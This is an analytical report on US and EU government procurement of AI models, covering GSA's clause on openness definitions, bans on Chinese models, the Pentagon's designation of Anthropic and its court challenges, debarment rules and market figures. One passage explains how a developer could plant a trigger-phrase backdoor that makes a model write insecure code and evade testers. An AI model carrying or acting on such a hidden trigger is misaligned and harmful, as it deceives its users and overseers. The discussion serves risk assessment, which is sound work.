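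Still, Palantir's argument is weaker for open-weight models than for closed ones. A firm that resells access to a closed model can't stop the developer from changing it. An integrator with the weights chooses the version, decides when to update it and can fine-tune it, so it has more control over the model's behaviour even though it had none over the original training.

Palantir also argued that GSA has no independent authority to make a government-wide rule. GSA did not withdraw the clause or wait for a formal rule. Because GSA used a deviation, the clause applies only to its own procurements for now. But those include the contracts that other agencies use, so in practice the clause differs little from a government-wide rule.

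### Three definitions of openness

The final text defines three kinds of open technology. For two of them, the prime contractor does not have to pass on ("flow down") the clause's requirements about origin, ownership, jurisdiction or foreign control.

| Term in the clause | What is public | Example | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open model | Architecture, weights, code for training, validation, inference and data processing, and all the datasets | Probably Olmo 3 | Yes |
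| Open-weight model | Weights, but not the corresponding training code and data | gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K3 | No |
| Open-LLM component | Source code, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute it | Open-source software for running a model | Yes |

For a model to count as fully open, its developer must make the training, validation and testing datasets available for inspection. An integrator that wants the relief should check each item, because developers sometimes withhold test questions to stop other models from training on them. A model that meets only the Open Source Initiative's looser definition might not qualify.

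Some models don't clearly fit any of the definitions. If a developer publishes a model's weights and training code but not its data, the model isn't fully open. It isn't clearly open-weight either, because that definition describes models whose code and data are both unavailable. It is sensible to assume that such a model gets no relief.

Open weights themselves probably don't count as an open-LLM component, though a contractor might argue that they do, particularly under Apache 2.0, which grants all the rights in the definition. A component must be software "available in source code form". Weights result from running training code on data, and nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code. It would also make little sense for GSA to define open-weight models separately and then give them the same relief through another definition. Will likewise reports that they don't get the exception.

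### Why open-weight models get no relief

GSA's reason probably has to do with what outsiders can inspect. The clause's definition of an open component refers to SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. SP 800-53 describes the main security advantage of open-source software as the ability of organisations to examine its source code. The clause's definition of a fully open model also requires the developer to make everything "publicly available for inspection". Users of an open-weight model can test how it behaves, but they can't check whether someone put false or malicious examples in its training data. That gives GSA more reason to ask who developed the model.

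This reasoning is sound up to a point. For example, a developer could train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular phrase and then write insecure code. Testers who don't know the phrase might never find this. The training data would give them somewhere to look, but nobody can read trillions of tokens. A developer could also leave the malicious examples out of the version it publishes, and retraining the model to check whether anything was left out would cost millions of dollars.

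A model's origin matters less for keeping government data secret. A file of weights contains only numbers and can't send prompts to its developer. The danger comes from the software around it. Some models on Hugging Face come with their own code, which runs on the user's machine, and an agent with internet access could send data out. An integrator can inspect that code and restrict that access no matter who trained the model, so it is hard to justify treating open-weight and fully open models differently on confidentiality grounds.

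The relief also covers only the terms a prime contractor passes on, and does not necessarily release the prime contractor from its own duties. For an American model, it removes little more than a few paragraphs from a subcontract. It would matter more for a foreign model such as Switzerland's Apertus, if Apertus meets the definition. The integrator's cloud host would not have to accept terms about Swiss control, but the integrator might still have to justify choosing a foreign model.

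### One bid with three possible models

Suppose a firm of twelve people bids for a $400,000 order to build the caseworkers' assistant. It would rent a managed service from an American cloud company, which would run the model and process the prompts. That makes the cloud company a subcontractor. The firm is considering three models:

- OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American open-weight model
- a version of Alibaba's Qwen that a hypothetical Texas company has fine-tuned and published
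- Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which is fully open

| Term | gpt-oss-120b | Texas version of Qwen | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | American; terms pass to the host | **Unclear**: Chinese base, American fine-tuning | American; terms need not pass to the host |
| Data handling | Depends on the host | Depends on the host, and on the Texas company if it sees agency data | Depends on the host |
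| Notice of changes | Manageable; **unclear** what is material | Same | Same |
| Factual accuracy | Configure and test | Also test for political positions learned in China | Configure and test; training data available to explain errors |
| Government testing | Easy to arrange; **unclear** standard | Same, with more risk of a bad result | Easy to arrange; **unclear** standard |

The American open-weight model and the fully open one are about equally easy to bid with, so the firm should choose between them mainly on how well they answer questions about benefits. The Texas model would have to be clearly better to justify its extra risk.

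OpenAI and the Allen Institute are both American, so the firm can describe either model as American with some confidence. With gpt-oss-120b, it must also include the terms on foreign control in its agreement with the cloud company. The cloud company can easily attest to its own ownership but may hesitate to attest to anything about OpenAI, so the firm should offer its own research on OpenAI instead.

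The Texas model is harder to classify. Under the June wording, the firm would have had to ask who "developed" it. Alibaba did nearly all the training, but the Texas company made the version on offer, and Americans would manage and operate it. The EU would settle a similar question by comparing compute, and under its one-third rule the Texas company would almost certainly not count as the new model's provider. GSA's clause has no known equivalent to that rule. The June draft's allowance for incidental components wouldn't have helped much, because the base model is the most important part of the product.

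The clause has terms on both origin and control. There is a good argument that Alibaba doesn't control the model in any practical sense, since it can't change or switch off a copy on American servers, but that doesn't address the model's origin. The firm should name the base model in its bid and ask the contracting officer in writing whether it is acceptable. Calling the product American without disclosing the base model would be dangerous, because a false statement made to win a federal contract can lead to a fraud claim.

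**Data handling.** The three models barely differ here, because none of their developers would receive government data. The cloud company's staff may see it only as needed for hosting, security, maintenance or support. If the firm instead rented bare servers and ran the model itself, the cloud company would still handle the data. But the terms pass to companies that deploy or operate AI, and it's unclear whether renting out machines counts as either.

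The Texas company becomes a subcontractor if the firm pays it to improve the model using caseworkers' prompts. It would then be developing AI with government data, and the firm would have to pass the clause's terms on to it, including those on foreign control.

Olmo 3 could also lose its relief if it is fine-tuned on agency records. The fine-tuning data would be private, so the new version would not be fully open, though the original still would be. If the firm also kept the new weights private, the new version would not be open-weight either. Putting the records in a searchable database instead of training on them avoids this, as it does under the EU's one-third rule. It also avoids the question of who owns weights trained on government data, which the definitions of data inputs and outputs don't settle.

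Open weights make it easier to meet the duty to give notice of material changes, since the files don't change until somebody replaces them. The firm mainly has to track the changes it makes itself. Changing the model's standing instructions, removing a filter or compressing the weights to save memory could each make the model's answers worse.

The clause sets no figure for what counts as material, so the firm needs its own test. Suppose it asks 500 questions about benefits before and after compressing the model, and accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. Treating the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

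√(0.90 × 0.10 / 500 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 500) ≈ 0.020

The three-point drop is only one and a half times the standard error, so it could easily be chance. With 5,000 questions, the standard error would fall to about 0.6 points, and the same drop would be clear evidence of a decline. Even then, the firm would have to decide whether three points matter to a caseworker. Giving notice takes little effort, so the firm should report a drop of that size.

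If researchers found a hidden flaw in gpt-oss-120b a year into the contract, the firm should tell the agency. Read literally, the requirement to report changes would not apply, because the model would be the same as before. But using a model the firm knows to be unsafe could violate other parts of the clause.

The clause also gives the agency access to a successor model and the chance to test it before switching. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy this, because notice that a model will be withdrawn is of little use without time to try the replacement. A reseller of closed models needs the developer's cooperation to keep an old version running, while the integrator can run both versions side by side for as long as the agency will pay for the chips.

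**Factual accuracy.** The contractor must make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model to prioritise accuracy. The firm in the example did not design or train any of the three. The natural reading is that it must make reasonable efforts in the steps it controls, such as giving the assistant current benefits law to search, instructing it to cite the relevant rule and testing how often it answers "I don't know". It's less clear whether reasonable efforts include fine-tuning a model that still performs badly, or choosing a better one.

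Chinese developers train their models to follow official positions on subjects such as Taiwan. This bias would seldom affect answers about disability payments, and the Texas company may have removed some of it, but the firm would still need to test for it. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute publishes a tool that finds passages in the training data matching the model's answers. The tool could help the firm explain an error to the agency, but it doesn't make the model more accurate.

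**Government testing.** The agency can test any of the three models for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. It could download the weights and run the tests on its own machines. Testing the weights alone might give misleading results, because caseworkers would use the model with the firm's instructions, filters and database, so the firm should offer the agency a test copy of the complete assistant.

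These tests have no known pass mark, and critics doubt that everyone will read the terms the same way. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means and worried that officials could use it to reject views they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording still left some room for political pressure, though less than the drafts did.

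A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. OMB gave agencies instructions for applying them in memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025. GSA removed the list of principles from the clause, which relieved Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University. She considers the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. But the order still binds agencies, and contractors must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods related to the principles.

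An integrator using a downloaded model can supply only what the developer published and the results of its own tests. For gpt-oss-120b and Olmo 3, the developers' reports give it a starting point. The Texas company might have published only a short model card, in which case the integrator would have to do more of the testing. The integrator should also keep a second model ready in case the agency suspends the first. This is fairly cheap with open weights, because the integrator can test the replacement in advance without paying for it until it is in use.

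### Security authorisation

A hosted assistant also needs permission to handle federal data, whichever model it uses. For cloud services this usually means FedRAMP, a government programme meant to assess a service's security once so that many agencies can rely on the result. TechNet's *Comments on Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001, Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) discusses FedRAMP alongside the clause.

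The provider first works out how much harm a breach would cause, which determines the controls it needs. These come from SP 800-53 and include access, encryption, logging and incident response. An assessor then tests the service, and an agency that wants to use it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The provider must then keep monitoring the service and reporting on it.

The authorisation covers the service rather than the weights, so whether one is needed depends on where the model runs and who operates it. OpenAI doesn't need an authorisation merely because an integrator downloaded gpt-oss-120b, and Olmo 3 doesn't gain one by being fully open.

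A small integrator has three main ways to handle security authorisation. It can offer the assistant as its own cloud service and seek FedRAMP authorisation, but for a firm of twelve people the work could easily cost more than a $400,000 order brings in. It can build on a cloud that is already authorised, which covers many controls, such as the physical security of the servers, though the agency still has to assess the software the firm adds. Or it can install the assistant on the agency's own machines. The agency must then authorise the system itself, but the firm doesn't need FedRAMP because it isn't selling a cloud service.

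The third option is available for all three models in the example but for few closed ones. It is most attractive to an agency that already owns suitable chips. Otherwise, the second option is usually the most practical. The integrator should then check that the authorisation covers the AI service it plans to use, since a cloud company may have authorisation for only some of its services.

Security authorisation may also help the integrator meet GSA's clause. According to PilieroMazza (2026), the June draft accepted FedRAMP compliance as proof that a contractor kept government data separate from other customers' data. The integrator should check that its own contract contains the same provision. FedRAMP does not test whether a model's answers are accurate or politically neutral, so an authorised service must meet the terms on accuracy and neutrality separately.

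## Recognising bans by origin, by name and for breaking the law

An integrator that accepts every term in GSA's clause can still lose the work if a public body has banned its model or the model's developer. US law bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using DeepSeek and other Chinese AI. In February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, an American developer. None of the frontier AI laws appears to make compliance a general condition of public contracts, but a developer that breaks one could lose contracts under older rules on unreliable suppliers.

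For an open-weight model, the main question is whether the ban applies to the model or to its developer. A ban on the model applies wherever anyone runs it, but a ban on the developer may only stop that company from signing contracts, which makes little difference if it just publishes files.

| Ground | Who decides | Evidence needed | Duration | How to challenge it | Reaches published weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
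| Origin (US defence ban) | Congress | Who developed the AI, and who controls that company | Until Congress changes the law | Lawsuit, or protest over a lost bid | Yes |
| Name (US supply chain designation) | The defence secretary, in the Anthropic case | Written finding of a supply chain risk | No fixed end | Federal court; which one depends on the statute | Yes, if it covers the product |
| Breach (US debarment) | An agency's debarring official | A conviction, or a preponderance of the evidence | Usually up to three years | Response to the agency, then federal court | Usually not |
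| Breach (EU exclusion) | The public body running the tender | A conviction, or other proof of grave misconduct | Usually up to three years, or five after a conviction | National review body or court | Usually not |

### Federal and state bans on Chinese models

The broadest American ban is Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), it prohibits the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or AI subject to foreign influence or control. The section names DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* adds that the ban also covers companies on certain government lists.

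Contractors also may not use such AI when performing contracts with defence and intelligence agencies, according to the law firm Freshfields. A contractor that used a Chinese model to write code for the Pentagon could therefore break the rule even if it never delivered the model. The defence secretary can grant waivers case by case, for purposes such as research. A separate section, 6604, directs intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Legis1.

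The ban depends on evidence about the company behind a model, so the Pentagon doesn't have to find a flaw in the model, and good test results are no defence. A constitutional challenge would also be difficult. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei both argued that Congress had unlawfully punished them by name in earlier defence acts, and both lost. A company that could prove it had no Chinese owner or controller would have a better case.

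Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, mainly because its app sends users' data to China. An American server running DeepSeek's published weights doesn't do that, and an order that only forbids installing the app wouldn't cover it, though an order against "DeepSeek AI" might. An integrator selling to a state should read the order itself, since press reports often describe both kinds of order as a ban on DeepSeek.

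No equivalent statute covers all federal civilian agencies. The No Adversarial AI Act would create one by directing the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies that assesses supply chain risks, to publish and update a list of AI developed by foreign adversaries. Agencies could not use listed AI without an exception. Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters announced the bill in June 2025 with members of the House, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025). Digital Policy Alert lists the House version, H.R. 4142, as under deliberation, and there is no sign that Congress has passed it. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. For now, civilian agencies mostly rely on contract terms such as GSA's on foreign control.

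Pressure for wider restrictions is growing. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China compared Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked, and then cost billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because replacing a telephone network means sending people to thousands of masts, while an integrator can often replace a model by changing the software and retesting it. But a firm has to know it is using a model before it can replace it, and the committees found much of the use hard to track. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor.

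Congress is also considering gentler legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

### Whether a ban covers an American fine-tune

It is unclear whether Section 1532 covers the Texas company's fine-tuned version of Qwen. On a narrow reading, the Texas company developed the version it sells, so the product is American. On a broad reading, the product is still mostly AI that Alibaba developed, and Alibaba is a covered company because it is based in China.

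The broad reading seems more likely to prevail. Otherwise, a supplier could avoid the ban with a few hours of fine-tuning. If Alibaba had trained the model to write insecure code in certain circumstances, the fine-tuning might not remove that behaviour. A defence contractor should therefore treat the Texas version as covered unless the Pentagon confirms in writing that it isn't. The case for treating a fine-tuned DeepSeek model as covered is even stronger, because the law names DeepSeek.

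The broad reading leaves open how much retraining would make a model American. The EU's one-third rule could supply a threshold, but it was designed to divide paperwork between companies and is a poor guide to whether a hidden behaviour has survived retraining. A model that an American company trained from random weights on a Chinese model's answers is easier to classify. It contains no Chinese weights, so it probably isn't AI that a Chinese company developed, although it may reproduce some of the Chinese model's behaviour.

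An agency that has a model's weights can check the supplier's account of the model's ancestry by comparing them with other models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy closely resembles its base, while two models trained separately have unrelated weights. This comparison wouldn't detect distillation, and the agency can't make it when the supplier offers only a hosted service. In those cases the agency has to rely on the supplier's word, backed by the penalties for lying to the government.

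### Export controls and sanctions

The administration also considered measures that would affect private companies. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing a July Axios report, describes a mix of regulatory pressure, procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings that would stop short of a general ban. The Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List the year before. It had not done so by October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

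An Entity List entry restricts what people may send to the listed company, such as American chips or software. It doesn't generally stop them from receiving something the company has published, so the same July article overstates its effect when it describes an entry as effectively blocking American access to the laboratories' technology. Listing Moonshot might make its next model harder to train and American cloud companies more nervous about hosting K3, but downloading K3 would not be an export to Moonshot.

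Export controls are also a poor way to restrict American open models after release, because US export rules generally exclude published information. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open ones. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

A control on a hosted model can take effect almost immediately. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the June export controls took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline worldwide because the controls required a licence for any foreign user and Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time. Moonshot couldn't switch off K3 in this way. Khawam argues that controls can still work on open weights if applied at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates are repositories,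 cloud companies and advanced chips, so controls would be more effective against K3 than against a small model that runs on a laptop.

Financial sanctions on a laboratory would stop American firms from paying for its hosted service or a commercial licence. Their effect on free downloads is less certain, partly because the main US sanctions statute protects the exchange of "informational materials", which may or may not include model weights. The Commerce Department can prohibit transactions in information technology from foreign adversaries, as it did with Kaspersky's software in 2024. This power is more suitable, and the department could use it to stop American companies from hosting or selling a Chinese model. That would remove the model from nearly all public contracts, though not from private machines.

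### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded a contract allowing all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He justified the order by saying that Anthropic had tried to force the military to obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added that no firm doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

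Two formal letters followed in March. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that each invoked a different statute:

- **Section 3252** of the defence procurement code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems.
- **Section 4713**, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security, defines the risk more broadly.

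Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, and the results were different.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on Section 3252 on 27 August. According to her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the statute concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, which suggested that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a deployed model. The day after the designation, a Pentagon official had also told Anthropic that they were "very close" to agreement.

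Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a fair process before acting. Section 3252 did not allow the secretary to exclude Anthropic from other agencies or to order every defence contractor to boycott it. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on Section 4713. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reading that the risk can come from "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not help its case, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The court also found that Anthropic had lost a contract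 because it refused a term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" in the same list, and concluded that it requires deliberate subversion and deceit. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being called a security threat. The majority's reading fits the phrase "any person" and gives the Pentagon certainty about a tool it depends on. But that reading makes a dangerous supplier hard to distinguish from one that openly refuses a term, and the Pentagon can already decline to buy from a supplier that refuses.

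Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. Lin's ruling stops the civilian agencies that carried out Trump's order from enforcing it further, although each may still choose another model for ordinary reasons.

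Neither result is secure. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. That prediction is reasonable, though three cases are a small sample.

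### Whether this could happen to an open-weight developer

A developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 is unlikely to have the same dispute, because the licence doesn't restrict how anyone uses the model. The Pentagon could use gpt-oss-120b for any lawful purpose without asking OpenAI. A community licence with a list of forbidden uses could cause a similar conflict. Meta's policy for Llama forbade military use, but in 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies.

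The majority's reasoning about new versions is also weaker for open-weight models. The majority said the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", so it would need Anthropic's next model. With an open-weight model, the Pentagon could pay someone else to fine-tune the version it has. It might still want the developer's next model, but it would depend less on the developer's goodwill.

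A designation could still hurt the firms that sell an open model. If the order covered the product as well as contracts with its developer, every integrator using the model in defence work would have to replace it. Anthropic told the court that its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients would fall by 50 to 100 percent if the orders took effect again. A developer that gives its weights away might lose almost nothing, but a small integrator with one Pentagon contract could lose most of its business.

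The integrator might also get little warning. In a brief supporting Anthropic, TechNet (2026) and other trade associations argued that the Pentagon had effectively debarred a company without the required process, and that its contradictory orders heavily burdened other firms trying to comply. These associations represent companies that sell to the government, but their complaint about process matches what Lin found under Section 3252.

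### Whether the frontier laws make compliance a contract condition

A developer that breaks the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act risks fines or civil penalties, but none of these laws automatically bars it from public contracts. Illinois's SB 315 appears to work the same way. The FRONTIER Act relies on civil penalties and emergency orders, and the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no contract ban.

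The AI Act comes closest, because Article 26 bars public authorities from using a high-risk AI system that its provider should have registered in the EU's database but did not. This duty applies to systems, and the deadline for most high-risk systems is now December 2027. If the benefits agency's assistant began deciding who was eligible, the integrator would probably have to register it, but the developer of the underlying model would not. The Commission can also restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market, which would affect both public and private buyers.

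An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would stop agencies from buying a suspended model from its developer while the order lasted. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through such an order. The Pentagon could still exclude a model on a different ground, as a supply chain risk, so the bill would not have prevented the dispute with Anthropic.

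### Debarment in the United States

Breaking a frontier law could still lead to debarment under the general federal rules. An agency's debarring official decides whether a firm is currently responsible enough to do business with the government. Debarment is meant to protect the government, not to punish the firm. The usual causes are fraud, bribery, false statements and serious failures on earlier contracts, but the official can also debar a firm for other conduct serious enough to affect its present responsibility.

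The official normally notifies the firm, which has 30 days to respond. If the firm disputes important facts and there has been no conviction, the official must establish those facts by a preponderance of the evidence. Debarment usually lasts no more than three years and applies across the executive branch. An official can also suspend a firm on weaker evidence during an investigation. The firm can ask a federal court to overturn either decision.

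A developer that published a transparency report two weeks late would probably not be excluded. One that knowingly lied about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids, would be more likely to be excluded, because honesty is central to the test. A conviction for wilfully defying an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would be even stronger evidence against a developer.

Debarment stops a firm from receiving contracts and most subcontracts, but it doesn't cover files the firm has already published. If OpenAI were debarred, an integrator could in principle keep using gpt-oss-120b, because using the model doesn't make OpenAI a subcontractor. A cautious contracting officer might still object. The integrator is at much greater risk from the rules, because it signs the contract and makes the statements in the bid. If it described the Texas version of Qwen as wholly American, it could be barred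 from federal work for three years.

### Exclusion from EU tenders

EU procurement law has a similar gap between the bidder and the publisher of a model. Under Directive 2014/24, a public body must exclude a bidder convicted of crimes such as corruption or fraud. It may also exclude one for "grave professional misconduct" that makes its integrity questionable, and member states can make this exclusion compulsory.

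A breach of the AI Act could count as grave misconduct. In *Generali-Providencia* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that an insurer could be excluded for a competition law infringement for which it had been fined. The directive's recitals also give violations of intellectual property rights as an example of grave misconduct. A fine for ignoring copyright opt-outs would therefore give a public body stronger grounds for exclusion than a fine for an incomplete technical file. The public body must act proportionately, and under the recitals minor irregularities should lead to exclusion only in exceptional circumstances.

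Each public body decides for its own tender, so a developer might be excluded in Lyon and accepted in Munich. Exclusion for misconduct without a conviction can last up to three years from the event. The bidder can avoid exclusion by "self-cleaning": paying for the damage, cooperating with investigators and changing how it works. For most larger contracts, the bidder also has at least ten days to challenge the result before the public body signs with someone else.

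A fine on Moonshot under the AI Act would not by itself exclude a Dutch integrator that runs K3. A public body that cares about the model's compliance would do better to put a requirement in the tender, such as that the developer has published its summary of training data. The requirement has to relate to what the body is buying. It would apply to the model whoever sold it, and an integrator could check whether the model meets it before bidding.

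### State buying rules

American states could do the same even if Congress overrides their frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act would leave them free to set their own procurement rules, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. California could then refuse to buy any assistant whose underlying model lacked a published safety framework. Such a rule could cover K3 even though it probably falls below SB 53's compute threshold.

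States' power as buyers has limits. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that barred firms from state contracts for repeatedly breaking federal labour law. The Court held that the state was using its purchases to punish conduct that Congress had left to federal authorities. The FRONTIER Act's exception would put states in a stronger position than Wisconsin was in, but setting requirements for the product itself would still be legally safer than blacklisting companies that broke a federal AI law.

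States should also avoid the mistake in GSA's June draft, which demanded attestations from developers who aren't party to the contract. They could instead require the integrator to provide certain public documents, which would cover nearly the same information without excluding those developers' models.

### Preferences for European or open suppliers

EU institutions want public bodies to buy more European AI, but most of their plans are not law.

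| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Court of Justice rulings of 2024 and 2025 | Law | Bidders from countries without a procurement agreement with the EU, such as China, have no right to equal treatment |
| Italy's AI law of 2025 | Law in Italy | Steers public buyers towards AI that keeps strategic data in Italy and is transparent about its training |
| Apply AI Strategy, October 2025 | Commission policy, not binding | Encourages public bodies to buy European, especially open-source AI |
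| Cloud and AI Development Act | Commission initiative, not law | Aims to have highly critical uses run on secure EU-based cloud capacity |
| Revision of the procurement directives | Commission initiative, not law | Would allow a preference for European products in strategic sectors |

The court rulings concern the bidder's nationality, so they let a public body reject a bid from Alibaba, but not necessarily one from a Dutch firm that runs Alibaba's weights in Amsterdam. The EU has no bloc-wide ban on Chinese models in public offices, but some national governments have acted. The Czech government, for instance, barred DeepSeek's products from its public administration in 2025.

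American bidders have more protection because the United States and the EU both belong to the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement. A rule that shut American firms out of contracts the agreement covers could breach the EU's commitments. A rule about where data must stay is easier to defend, and open-weight models can easily comply with it because an integrator can run them on a European server wherever the developer trained them.

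The effect of a preference for open models would depend on how the law defined "open". If it used the AI Act's licence conditions, Apache 2.0 models would qualify and K3 would not. If it required transparent training, as Italy's law encourages, it would favour Switzerland's Apertus over Mistral's open-weight models, even though Mistral is based in the EU and Apertus's developers are not. European legislators who want both openness and local suppliers will sometimes have to choose.

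## Judging what exclusion would do to competition and public buyers

If a public body stops buying products that contain an open-weight model, the firms that host, modify and sell the model lose business. The model's developer may lose nothing, because nobody was paying it for the weights, whereas the developer of a closed model would lose revenue if a public body stopped buying it.

### Excluding a developer and excluding its model

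Suppose a small firm builds the caseworkers' assistant on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and sells it to a benefits agency for $400,000. The firm pays $60,000 to a cloud host and $20,000 to a company that fine-tuned the model, and OpenAI gets nothing. The agency could keep the assistant if it excluded OpenAI as a company, but not if it excluded gpt-oss-120b. Excluding the model would lose the three firms $400,000 of business between them, and OpenAI would lose a user it may not have known about.

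| What the government excludes | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer loses its sales, and agencies lose the model unless a reseller can still offer it | Agencies can keep using the model through other firms |
| The model | The developer loses its sales of that model | Hosts, modifiers and integrators lose sales; the developer may lose nothing |

This makes exclusion a weak way to enforce safety rules against open-weight developers. It deters a developer only if the profit at risk exceeds the cost of complying, which was about $1.5 million in the earlier example of a developer just above 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot probably sells almost nothing to US agencies, so it has little to lose. Mistral has more at stake because it sells services around its models to European governments. A developer that wants its model widely used would also care if integrators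 began to avoid the model.

Exclusion can also punish an integrator for a developer's breach that it couldn't prevent or detect. A tender requirement that the integrator can check before bidding, such as a published safety framework, avoids this and lets the developer make its model eligible again by publishing the document. A ban based on country of origin creates no such incentive, because a Chinese developer such as Alibaba would stay excluded however carefully it tested its models.

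### Lost sales

The federal AI market is small compared with total federal purchasing, but it is growing quickly. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, counted 1,743 new contracts with AI in their descriptions between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion to them, or about $2.9 billion a year. GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) counted differently and found $5.6 billion over three years, or about $1.9 billion a year. Even the higher annual figure is less than 0.4% of the roughly $793 billion in federal contracts in fiscal year 2025, a total reported in *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

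The contracts that Denford and colleagues counted could be worth $91.8 billion if agencies spent up to the contract limits, and the Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of that. The Pentagon's existing ban on Chinese AI therefore already covers nearly all of this market. A ban limited to civilian agencies would affect contracts worth at most $1.1 billion, although these counts miss AI that agencies buy as part of ordinary software.

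Nobody appears to have published how many federal contracts use open-weight models. The best commercial figures come from Vercel, whose AI Gateway lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one service:

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
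| August | 56% | 14% |

The figures up to July come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). By mid-October, heise online (2026) was reporting a share above 70% of tokens. On OpenRouter, a similar service, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz found that open-weight models produced about 69% of the tokens from models he could classify as open or closed.

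These shares are a poor guide to what governments use. For July, Vercel counted only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open-weight developers. All four are Chinese, so the figures leave out American models such as gpt-oss-120b and mostly describe models that the Pentagon can't buy. Vercel's gateway also handles only a small part of the market. It routes tens of trillions of tokens a month, while the hosting company Fireworks says it serves more than 40 trillion a day on customers' customised models alone. Lambert (2026) cites the Fireworks figure in *How big is the open model economy today?* and calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

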